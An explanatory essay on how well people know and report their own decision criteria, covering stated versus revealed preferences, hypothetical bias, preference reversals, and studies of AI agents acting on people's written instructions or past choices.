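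In three of their five studies, 723 Americans each made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, with ratings for attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose. The researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had considered and picked the one they had used most. They also read a plain description of each shortcut and said how well it fitted what they had done.

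| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, counting only each person's three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Share who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

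A correlation of 1 means that a person's reported weights rise and fall exactly in step with the fitted ones, and 0 means the two are unrelated. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowers the average correlations only slightly. The high correlations also did not come only from people knowing which attributes they had ignored, though the correlation for films drops noticeably when only the three attributes with the most weight are included. The film results may be weaker because films with good plots probably tend to have good dialogue too, which would make the fitted weights less certain.

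People knew less about their method than about their weights. Fewer than half described their method fully correctly, though that was still two to three times the rate expected from guessing, about 17%. People who used a particular shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as people who didn't.

Reported weights can also be wrong in an important way even when they correlate highly with fitted weights. Suppose the flat-hunter reports weights of 0.5 on commute, 0.4 on daylight and 0.1 on rent, while the weights that fit her choices are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The correlation is 0.88, higher than the average in any of the three studies, but switching from her reported weights to the fitted ones changes the preferred flat from P to Q. She would be right that rent hardly matters to her and that the other two criteria matter a lot, but her one remark to the agent would be wrong.

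### Knowing more than an onlooker

People might report their criteria accurately without special insight, by remembering their choices and working out what those choices had in common. They might also rely on common knowledge, such as that most renters care about size, and an onlooker could do either. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each of 421 new participants all the choices that one earlier participant had made, and paid them according to how accurately they described that person's weights and method. The earlier participants had received no such bonus.

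The people who had made the choices still did better than the onlookers. For homes, their answers had an average correlation of 0.80 with the fitted weights, compared with about 0.63 for the onlookers. For films, the averages were 0.57 and about 0.32. The choosers were also more likely to describe the whole method correctly. Nisbett and Bellows, by contrast, found that people who had never judged the applicant gave much the same answers as people who had.

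The choosers' advantage suggests introspection, but it could also come from private knowledge of their past. The flat-hunter may remember turning down a dark flat five years ago, which an onlooker wouldn't know about. If this explained the advantage, people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films should have given more accurate reports, but they didn't. Onlookers who resembled the chooser in age, sex and other respects also did no better than other onlookers. As a stronger test, Morris and colleagues propose using a subtle visual cue to change how people choose in a way they couldn't predict, then checking whether they can report the change.

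Before publishing, the researchers described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. On average, the experts predicted that 36% of people would describe their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

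Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from near perfect to worse than chance, though some of this variation may be noise because each person's correlation rests on only nine attributes. Measures of reasoning ability, attention and experience did not reliably predict who would be accurate, nor did questionnaires about how reflective people thought they were. A system therefore can't determine how far to trust the flat-hunter's list by asking her whether she is good at understanding herself.

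### When somebody has already listed the criteria

The participants who chose between homes made a hundred choices, each with every attribute shown in a table. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the questions at the end named the same nine attributes. Little outside the table could sway them except the order of the homes or attributes, and the researchers randomised both.

At a real viewing, no table lists the flat's attributes, so a flat-hunter put off by the landlord's manner has to notice his influence unprompted. She may instead think of the reasons people usually give for rejecting flats, as the shoppers did with the stockings. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody presents it explicitly. They also caution that people may weigh attributes differently in such a table than they would when renting a home.

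Repetition may also have made the reports easier. Someone who decides at the fifth choice to go by size alone, and does so for the remaining 95, has a simple rule to remember. However, people who used several attributes also gave fairly accurate reports. Repetition might equally have made the reports harder, by turning a low-stakes choice into a habit that people paid little attention to.

People can misreport even a criterion with an obvious name. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that participants preferred AI help with emails that took more effort to write, but believed that urgency drove their decisions. Urgency is a natural reason to want help, so their answers fit Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people rely on general theories about themselves. However, neither effort nor urgency explained the preferences very well, since a model that used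 the emails' attributes predicted only about 60% of them correctly.

Sometimes a person can't report a criterion because she doesn't know the attribute exists. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that shopping assistants should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them. In one of its trials, a simulated customer said they were "open" or "flexible" about a garment's sleeves and colour. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepted this after one round of questions and offered to start looking. A customer who says this may not mind which style she gets, or she may not yet have seen the ones she would hate.

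### Writing instructions for an AI agent

People who rate a list of attributes on scales also don't have to find their own words. When Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct ready-made statements about their tastes, the corrections usually improved predictions. People who delegate a decision to an AI agent often start with an empty text box instead.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can describe their own decision criteria. Their 267 participants first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a sure payment or a chance of a larger one. They then wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could see their earlier choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agent's.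 Both the agent's choices and their own could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write a useful instruction.

The researchers then set up several versions of the agent, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and gave each version different information.

| What the agent received | Share of later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
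| The person's written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The agent predicted 65% of choices correctly without knowing anything about the person, so the instruction improved accuracy by six percentage points and the 13 choices improved it by nine. Predictions based on the choices were slightly more accurate for both easy and difficult pairs. A standard economic model with a logit choice rule reached 75% when fitted to the same choices, so the language model seems to have made reasonable use of them.

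Two choices did as well as the written instruction when they came from the hard pairs of lotteries or from the pairs designed to reveal a well-known inconsistency. Choices from the easy pairs were less informative because in some of those pairs one lottery was better in every respect, and nearly everyone chooses the same way in those.

The economist Maurice Allais made that kind of inconsistency famous in 1953. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40. If both chances are divided by four, the choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, they should still prefer the chance of $30. Many people switch to the chance of $40, and some reverse in the opposite direction with other odds.

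Among people who showed none of the reversals in the experiment, the agent given their choices and the agent given their instruction were about equally accurate. Each reversal a person showed, up to four, was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent given their instruction and 2.6 points for the agent given their choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. A person who simply takes the highest average payment can say so in one sentence, but someone who dislikes risk when one option is certain, and not when both are long shots, has more to explain and may never have noticed the pattern.

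The instructions that Claude wrote show that text can convey most of what the choices reveal. Claude had the same information that participants had on their screens. Its instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's, and used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. People more often wrote about the "highest" payment and the "chance" of getting it. Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to articulate their preferences. Participants may also have rushed, since their instructions were short and some may have stopped soon after the minimum time. Instructions that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote, however, were no better than people's own, leading to 71% accuracy when GPT-5.4 used them.

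The advantage of choices also varied a lot between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of people, the agent with the instruction did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom the agents differed picked the better one, which could easily be luck. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistake was in their expectations. On average, those who picked the agent with the instruction thought the instruction was a better guide to their preferences than their choices, but their choices were the better guide.

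Ellis and Huang also gave one agent both kinds of evidence. In about a quarter of the later decisions, the choices favored one lottery and the instruction favored the other. Claude followed the instruction in 67% of its conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49% of its own. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to training, because Anthropic trains its models to follow explicit written principles, while OpenAI relies on people's ratings of answers. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the two models differ in many other ways.

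Since each decision was between two lotteries, one of the two conflicting predictions was always right. The three-point gap in overall accuracy implies that the choices were right in about 56% of Claude's conflicts. Claude therefore leaned towards the instruction even though it was right slightly less often than the choices. A person using such an agent could not tell this from its behaviour, and another company's model might pick a different lottery given the same instruction and choices.

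### When a description predicts well

Written descriptions have done much better in research on recommendations. Services that recommend films or books often use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the histories of people with similar tastes. This works badly for new users (the cold-start problem). In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared these histories with free-form text profiles of people's preferences. Predictions from the text were much better than collaborative filtering for people with short histories, and stayed competitive as the histories grew. A language model could also condense the text into a small table of named features while keeping most of its predictive value.

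*Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) found a similar pattern with people who both described their tastes and rated individual items. When people had rated only a few items, recommendations based on their descriptions alone were competitive with those based on their ratings.

These results are compatible with those of Ellis and Huang, partly because the studies compared text with different alternatives. In the lottery experiment, the language model interpreting the choices was given every prize and probability, so it could identify two different choices as both cautious. Basic collaborative filtering uses only records of who chose what. If someone watches a courtroom drama, the record doesn't show whether they like courtrooms or the lead actor. The method needs many other people's histories to make a good guess, whereas the viewer can say which it was.

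A text profile that predicts a person's choices well is evidence of self-knowledge only if the person wrote it from what they knew about themselves. Claude's instructions for the lotteries predicted choices well without any introspection, because Claude had worked backwards from the choices. Cruz and colleagues' main finding is therefore about how much text can convey. The lottery experiment and the 2023 study of written tastes are more direct evidence of how much of that information people can supply unaided.

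People may also be better at explaining particular choices than at writing a general rule. SynoSys' *Preprint on decision-making and large language models* describes work by Kamil Fulawka, Ralph Hertwig and Dirk Wulff, who used language models to identify the reasons in people's written explanations of their lottery choices. Models based on these reasons predicted choices better than prospect theory, a leading psychological theory of how people treat risk. The reasons depended strongly on the structure of each problem. Someone who avoids the worst outcome in one lottery and chooses the most likely prize in another could explain both choices accurately, but would find it hard to cover both in a 239-character instruction. But an explanation written after a choice may partly restate it, so it can seem more insightful than it is.

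Even an accurate description helps only if the system can use it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people's descriptions of themselves did not improve predictions of how they would rank new AI answers. The model measured how similar each answer was to the person's description, and this measure would miss much of what a description says. A brief answer about tax would suit someone who wrote "I hate long answers", but it doesn't resemble that sentence. A language model given the sentence as an instruction might have made better use of it.

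How accurately people report a preference also depends on what kind of preference it is. Many tastes in films are for kinds of film, most of which have ordinary names. Choices between lotteries depend more on how much money a person will give up for a better chance of winning, which few people have ever had to put into words. The flat-hunter has both kinds of preference. She could write "no basements" and rule out hundreds of listings that she would otherwise have to reject one at a time. But she may find it easier to choose between two flats than to say how much extra rent she would pay to save ten minutes on the train.

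## When stated and revealed preferences diverge

Suppose an agent presses the flat-hunter for a figure anyway, and she says she would pay £80 a month more to live ten minutes nearer work. A week later she turns down a flat that is ten minutes nearer and costs only £60 more. She may not know her own criteria as well as she thinks. She could also know them perfectly well and still give an answer that her choice contradicts, because she didn't have to pay the £80 when she named it, because naming a price is a different task from choosing a flat, or because she may have been tired at the viewing. Whether an observer should doubt the £80 or the refusal depends on which explanation is right.

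### Payments that nobody has to make

People usually say they would pay more for something than they actually do, and economists call the difference hypothetical bias. To measure it, experimenters ask people what they would pay for something, such as a hunting permit or an electric juicer, and compare the answers with what the same people, or a similar group, pay in a real sale. A ratio of 2 means the stated amount was twice the amount paid.

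The direction of the bias is better established than its size. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated their valuations by an average factor of about three. A few years later, *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, covered 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The average ratio of stated to actual value was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35, because a few extreme results, the largest of them 25, pulled the average up. For example, the ratios 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 8 have an average of 2.61 and a median of 1.35, though four of the five show a modest bias or none.

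Extreme results also affected List and Gallet's conclusions about causes. They had found a larger bias when people were asked what they would accept to give something up than when they were asked what they would pay to get it. Only eight of their comparisons concerned giving something up, and two of those, both from one experiment, had ratios at least 17 times the average of the others. That experiment also used an open question for the hypothetical value and an auction for the real one, so this change may explain part of the difference. Murphy and colleagues therefore counted only comparisons in which researchers asked what people would pay in money and used the same method for the hypothetical and real values.

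Many studies in later reviews tried to reduce the bias by warning people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate (a technique called cheap talk), telling them that their answers could affect a real decision, or asking afterwards how certain they were and adjusting for doubtful answers. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, reviewed 131 studies and found that all three techniques helped. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, found an average ratio of 1.42 in comparisons that used such techniques and 2.52 in those that didn't. Their overall average of 2.11 therefore depends partly on how many of the comparisons used them. The median was 1.41, close to Murphy and colleagues' figure.

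What people are valuing also matters. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) found an average overstatement of only 21% across 77 studies. Earlier reviews had included many public goods, such as environmental protection, which people rarely buy. Familiarity may explain some of the difference, since *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias* (2012) reports that adding these two variables substantially improved models of the bias. But the reviews differ on whether the bias is smaller for private goods and whether it is larger among students. Murphy and colleagues note that no theory explains the bias well enough to settle which variables belong in a model.

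Exaggeration by a constant factor would do little harm to someone inferring criteria. If the flat-hunter says she would pay £80 for a shorter commute and £40 for a balcony, but would really pay half of each, her answers still show that the shorter commute is worth twice as much to her. However, the exaggeration seems to grow with the sum. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, people who say they would pay $7.18 actually pay $3.89, while those who say $26.55 pay $10.24, so the ratio of stated to actual payment rises from 1.84 to 2.59. If her answers follow the same pattern, the £80 is more inflated than the £40, and her answers overstate how much more she values the commute than the balcony.

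A standard correction can't fix this for everyone. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), a review of 67 studies, found that warning people about hypothetical bias lowers their stated values by about 20% on average. That would reduce a ratio of 1.35 to 1.08, but a ratio of 2.60 only to 2.08, and it would make the stated values of someone who wasn't exaggerating 20% too low.

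Hypothetical questions can also exaggerate how strongly people would react to a change. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses an American survey that in 2016 asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working two years later in different states of health. The answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The 2018 survey recorded people's actual health and work, which implied a smaller effect, particularly for people approaching retirement age. People in poor health differ from others in ways that could distort this second estimate, but correcting for those differences changed it little. This suggests that the hypothetical answers were the larger source of error, provided that those answers captured the relevant differences between people.

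### Choosing and pricing

Real money doesn't remove every disagreement. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets like these:

- The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet and the long shot are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot when they valued each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Such answers, known as preference reversals, can't all follow from one ranking, because someone who values the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5 ought to choose the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers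 playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published a test designed to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, and the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists. They asked people to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and then drew an offer at random. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the person sold the bet for the full offer, and otherwise they played it. This procedure encouraged honest prices because people could only lose money by naming a false one.

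The reversals persisted when the payments were real. People who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without real payments and 70% of the time with them. People who had chosen the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 10% of the time without real payments and 13% with them. If carelessness alone had caused the reversals, the rates in the two directions should have been closer.

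In a 1990 study, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most of the reversals to the prices people gave. They also asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Some people priced the long shot above that sum but took the cash, so they had priced the bet too high by the standard of their own choices. Overpricing of the long shot accounted by itself for about two thirds of the reversals. Because a price is an amount of money, having to name one seems to make people give more weight to the size of the prize.

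If people had fixed preferences, their choices and honest prices should rank the options the same way. Grether and Plott suggested that perhaps no principle of optimisation lies behind even the simplest choices. A less drastic possibility is that people have one ranking, which their choices show and their prices distort. The finding about overpricing fits this, but it can't show that choices are free of distortion, because Tversky and colleagues judged the prices against choices.

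Many psychologists concluded that people construct some of their preferences while answering. The two bets are nearly equal in value and each is better in one respect, so a small shift in attention can change which one seems better. Other preferences need not be constructed this way. If the flat-hunter hates basements, she will both reject a basement flat and offer little for it. But if two flats are close contenders, a tool that asks what rent she would pay for each may rank them differently from a tool that asks her to pick one.

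Many market researchers prefer to infer what people would pay from their choices among products with different features and prices, since this is more like shopping than answering a direct question. Yet Schmidt and Bijmolt found that, when the choices were hypothetical, this method overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. Murphy and colleagues had earlier found less bias with choice-based methods. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Murphy and colleagues counted asking people whether they would accept a single stated price as a choice method, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question.

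### Real choices that go against a person's interests

Choices with real consequences can also mislead an observer. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla probably reveals both. The paper lists five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing by others, and choices between present and future. Most of its evidence comes from Americans saving for retirement.

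When people choose passively, they keep the default that somebody else has set. At four companies where employees had to sign up for a savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. After the companies began enrolling everyone who didn't opt out, the figures were 86% to 96%. It is unlikely that so many employees' wishes changed with the enrolment rule. When companies required everyone to answer yes or no, enrolment tended to be between these levels, but closer to the level under automatic enrolment. This suggests that many of those who had never signed up did want to save.

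At one company, two thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of that group planned to save more within the next two months, but almost none did. An observer who looked only at their accounts would conclude that they were content with how much they saved.

Complexity makes people put off a decision, avoid the complicated options or misjudge what an option is worth. Participation in savings plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds offered. Companies raised participation by 10 to 22 percentage points when they offered a single ready-made combination of savings rate and investments, even though the other choices were still available. Someone searching through 400 flat listings may likewise take the first tolerable flat, and her choice would then reflect the length of the list more than how much she values daylight.

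People with limited experience haven't yet learned which choices they will regret. New credit card holders pay about five times as much in fees as people who have held a card for at least four years, and paying a fee one month makes them a third less likely to pay it the next. Their early late fees are therefore poor evidence of what they prefer. But people get little practice at decisions like retiring, and a person renting her first flat may not learn how much she minds traffic noise until she has slept there.

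Marketing can make people pay more for the same thing. Funds that track the same index of American shares charge fees that differ by a factor of about ten, and differences in service don't explain the range. Beshears and colleagues attribute part of it to effective branding. A buyer's choice of an expensive fund may therefore reflect the advertising she saw rather than her preferences.

Choices between present and future can conflict even when nobody else interferes. Suppose applying for a flat takes effort worth 4 today and brings a benefit worth 6 next week. The flat-hunter counts anything that happens later than today at half its value, a pattern called present bias. When she considers the application a week in advance, both the effort and the benefit are in the future:

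value in advance = −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1

She therefore plans to apply. On the day itself, the effort counts in full:

value on the day = −4 + ½ × 6 = −1

She puts off applying. If she could have made a binding commitment a week earlier, she would have chosen to apply. Her choices reveal opposite preferences depending on when she makes them. When she says "I'll apply next week," she truthfully states what she wants in advance but poorly predicts what she will do.

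Behaviour sometimes supports such statements, even when people fail to carry them out. In a survey from 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in a failed attempt during the previous year. Someone who only wanted to sound sensible would have no reason to go a day without cigarettes.

The five conditions can distort statements as well as choices. Many employees put all their retirement savings into their own employer's shares, so they could lose their job and their savings together. In surveys, employees on average rate these shares as less risky than a fund spread over many companies. Their stated views match their choices, but both rest on the same mistake. Agreement between stated and revealed preferences therefore does not prove that either reflects what serves the person.

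### Impulse and reflection

People make many quick choices within a few minutes on social media, and platforms use these choices to decide what to show next. Stanford University (2026) describes a feed algorithm that predicts how likely each user is to follow, read, repost and especially reply, and uses the prediction as a measure of the user's interests, so an angry reply to a post counts as interest in similar posts.

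Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well this works on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

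Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger and more hostility towards people's political opponents. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, so their behaviour seemed to favour that feed even though they said they wanted its political tweets less.

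The gap appears for political tweets but not for tweets in general, so it is narrower than critics of social media usually suggest. The study also compares people's statements with an algorithm's selection, not with what each person clicked. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and answering questions about some twenty tweets may have tired them.

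Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. In the Facebook audit that Kleinberg et al. describe, people's considered answers were more even-handed than their feeds, whereas on Twitter they favoured their own political side. People may therefore want some partisanship even on reflection. But participants chose from only twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so they may have had few civil tweets from opponents to choose.

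Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what young American adults did with what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and respond as they naturally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but they hadn't engaged significantly more with posts from such sources in the mock feed.

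Kim and colleagues counted a person as having a gap if they gave low-quality news at most one of the ten coins and then engaged with it. This definition leaves out gaps in the other direction, such as spending four coins on fact-checking and then scrolling past it. Of the 38 people who passed the initial checks, 34 met the definition. The researchers excluded the other four because they wanted to study how people explain the gap, and their final sample was 20 people. The study is therefore useful for understanding those explanations, but it can't show how common such gaps are.

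Several participants blamed the platforms for rewarding controversy. One said that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many similar ones. Besides impulse, a lack of knowledge could also explain why people's choices diverge from their stated preferences. In a later exercise, the researchers asked participants to design an ideal feed for an invented person. Two participants wanted the feed to be educational and trustworthy, but they didn't know which news sources were reliable and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. They might have made the same mistake even with unlimited time to reflect.

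People may also give coins to fact-checkers because it seems respectable. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure by not labelling any posts as low-quality and having participants design the ideal feed for someone else. The second precaution creates another problem, because people may want more wholesome news for others than for themselves. Clicks are better evidence of what a person wants to read if the gap between clicks and coins comes from wanting to seem respectable, while coins are better evidence if it comes from clicking on impulse.

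### Gaps that come from the measurement

The coins and clicks could also diverge without impulse or respectability playing a part, because only the coins were limited. A participant could like every post on the mock feed, but each coin she gave to one post left fewer for the others. Someone who mildly enjoys partisan memes and strongly values science news could click on both and give all her coins to science. Her answers would count as a gap, even though she had been consistent.

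People often answer a different question when they state a general preference than when they make a particular choice. Suppose the flat-hunter gives commute a weight of 0.6 and daylight and rent 0.2 each, and tells the agent that commute matters most. The agent then shows her two flats with the same rent. One scores 0.1 higher on commute, which is worth 0.06 to her, and the other scores 0.6 higher on daylight, which is worth 0.12. She takes the brighter flat, but her remark was still true, because it was about flats in general and these two happened to have similar commutes.

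Her original choice of Q over P was different, because those flats differed by the same amount on commute and daylight. An observer has to know how much the options differed on each criterion to tell the two cases apart. It would help to ask her about the same range, for instance whether five minutes off the commute matters more to her than a south-facing window.

The answers people are allowed to give can also change the size of the gap. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Mind the Gap*, using 24 language models rather than people. They asked each model which of two abstract values mattered more, such as privacy or truthfulness, and then gave it dilemmas where such values conflicted. When the models always had to pick a side, the ranking from their stated answers often agreed poorly with the ranking from their choices in the dilemmas. For one model, the correlation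 rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers left those answers out of its ranking. When models could also decline to pick a side in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the few remaining choices gave correlations near zero or below.

These figures don't measure how large the gap is in humans, but a survey of people could have the same fault. If the flat-hunter has no view on whether a balcony matters more than a lift, a form that makes her tick one will record a stated preference that her choices can easily contradict. If the form lets her answer "it depends", her choices won't contradict her answer, but there will also be no stated preference to compare them with.

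Noise produces disagreement even when a person's criteria are fixed and both methods ask exactly the same question. With the daylight weights at scale 5, the flat-hunter picks Q over P with probability 0.77. Suppose she says which she would take, and later chooses between them, with independent errors each time. The probability that her two answers differ is

2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.35

She would contradict herself about a third of the time even with no difference between what she says and what she wants. If researchers gave four such pairs to a large group of people like her, more than 80% would show at least one mismatch. A study that kept only the people with a mismatch would be selecting them partly by chance.

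Researchers can check for this by asking the same kind of question twice. If people who choose twice between the same flats contradict themselves 35% of the time, a 50% rate of disagreement between statements and choices would be a sign of a gap, but a 35% rate would not. The direction of the contradictions is also informative. Independent errors of this kind should produce both sorts of contradiction about equally often, whereas preference reversals with the two bets were mostly in one direction.

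Several of these causes could explain why the flat-hunter said she would pay £80 but refused at £60. If she overstated the amount because the question was hypothetical, we would expect her to pay less than she says for other improvements too. If she was putting off the effort of moving, we would expect her to turn down flats at any rent until her lease runs out. If the mismatch was noise, she may well say yes next week.

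| Cause | Expected direction of the gap | Evidence it makes less trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to pay | Stated amounts are too high, especially large ones | Stated amounts |
| Choosing and pricing are different tasks | Prices favour the bigger prize, and choices the better odds | Prices of long shots above all, though choices aren't a neutral standard |
| Passive choice | Behaviour stays with the default | Choices nobody actively made |
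| Complexity or limited experience | Behaviour favours delay or simple options, or varies with mistakes | Early or hurried choices, and uninformed statements |
| Marketing by others | Behaviour favours the promoted option | Choices, and statements too if the marketing has persuaded the person |
| Present against future | Behaviour favours immediate rewards over plans | Choices on the day as a guide to long-term aims, and plans as forecasts |
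| Impulse | Clicks favour whatever grabs attention | Quick engagement |
| Wanting to seem respectable | Statements favour worthy options | Statements |
| Different questions | Depends on how the questions differ | The measured gap itself |
| Noise | No consistent direction | Any single answer or choice |

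## Combining what people say with what they choose

An observer who knows why the flat-hunter's £80 and her refusal conflict knows which to discount, but not by how much. Ignoring either would usually waste information. Her choices involve rent she will really pay but are limited to flats on the market, whereas her statements can be about any flat she can imagine but don't commit her to paying for it.

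### One set of weights from two sources

A city planning its first tram line can record how people travel now, but those records can't show what anyone thinks of trams. The city can ask people whether they would take one, though their answers may be too optimistic. In 1990 the transport researchers Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published a way to fit one model to both kinds of data, an approach known as joint estimation. In its simplest form, an option's score is

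in actual choices: s₁ × weighted sum

in survey answers: s₂ × (weighted sum + bias terms)

The weights are the same in both lines, so both sources help to estimate them. The scale factors differ because people may be more or less consistent in their survey answers than in their actual travel choices. The bias terms apply only to the survey and allow for errors the researcher expects, such as enthusiasm for anything new. The researcher sets s₁ to 1 by convention and estimates s₂ relative to it.

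In the city where bright flats are always quiet, suppose a researcher fits one logit model to renters' actual choices and another to their choices between invented flats, whose daylight and noise vary independently. The fitted coefficients are:

| | Actual choices | Choices between invented flats |
|---|---|---|
| Short commute | 1 | 2 |
| Daylight and quiet together | 4 | 8 (6 for daylight, 2 for quiet) |
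| Low rent | 2 | 2 |

The survey's coefficients for commute and for daylight and quiet combined are twice as large as those from actual choices, which a survey scale of 2 would explain. People may choose more consistently in a survey because factors it leaves out, such as a smelly stairwell, can't affect their answers. Dividing the survey's coefficients by 2 gives a weight of 3 for daylight and 1 for quiet, a split that could not be estimated from the actual choices alone.

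Rent doesn't fit this pattern. Its survey coefficient should be 4 but is only 2, perhaps because people care less about money they won't have to pay. The researcher can give rent its own bias term and estimate its weight from the actual choices. Without that correction, the survey implies that renters would give up three points of rent score for one point of daylight, while their actual choices imply 1.5.

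In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for whether two sets of coefficients differ only in scale. When the test fails, the researcher has to decide which weights the two sources share. The numbers in the table would also fit renters who are equally consistent in both settings but exaggerate everything except rent in surveys. Both explanations predict the same actual choices, so picking the wrong one does no harm here. An error in the split between daylight and quiet would matter more. If people had exaggerated quiet alone, the survey's total would have been above 8. If they had also played down daylight by the same amount, the total would have stayed at 8, and the researcher couldn't have detected the error from it.

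The separate scale also corrects only for noise, so a model could assign a high scale to answers that are very consistent but wrong. For example, a renter might say in every survey that rent is all that matters, yet never act on it.

### When the answers and the choices come from different people

In Méango and colleagues' method, what people say has to sort them into types, but it doesn't have to resemble what they do. They compare two job-seekers who report how likely they would be to take various jobs. One says 90% for every job, and the other says 90% when the wage is high and 10% otherwise. Both may overstate their willingness to work, but the second is clearly more sensitive to pay.

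The method could help researchers estimate how many renters would move out within two years if they lived beside a railway line. Of those who live there, 20% moved out. That figure is probably too low for renters in general, because people who hate noise avoid such flats. Suppose the researchers had asked a sample of renters beforehand how likely they would be to move if they lived beside the line:

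| Stated chance of moving | Share of all renters | Share of renters beside the line | Share of those beside the line who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| High | 50% | 20% | 60% |

If the researchers can match each person's answer to what that person did, they take the moving rate for each type and average the rates using the shares among all renters:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%

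It makes no difference whether the second group had put their chance of moving at 70% or 95%, as long as their answers set them apart from the first group.

Often the survey and the records of behaviour cover different people. Researchers sometimes arrange this deliberately, because answering a survey can change what someone does. In the renter example, they would know that 20% of the people beside the line moved, but not how those movers would answer the survey. The rate for all renters would be 12.5% if every mover would give a low answer and 50% if every mover would give a high one, so unmatched data give a range instead of a single figure. Without any survey, the range would be 5% to 80% if a quarter of renters live beside the line.

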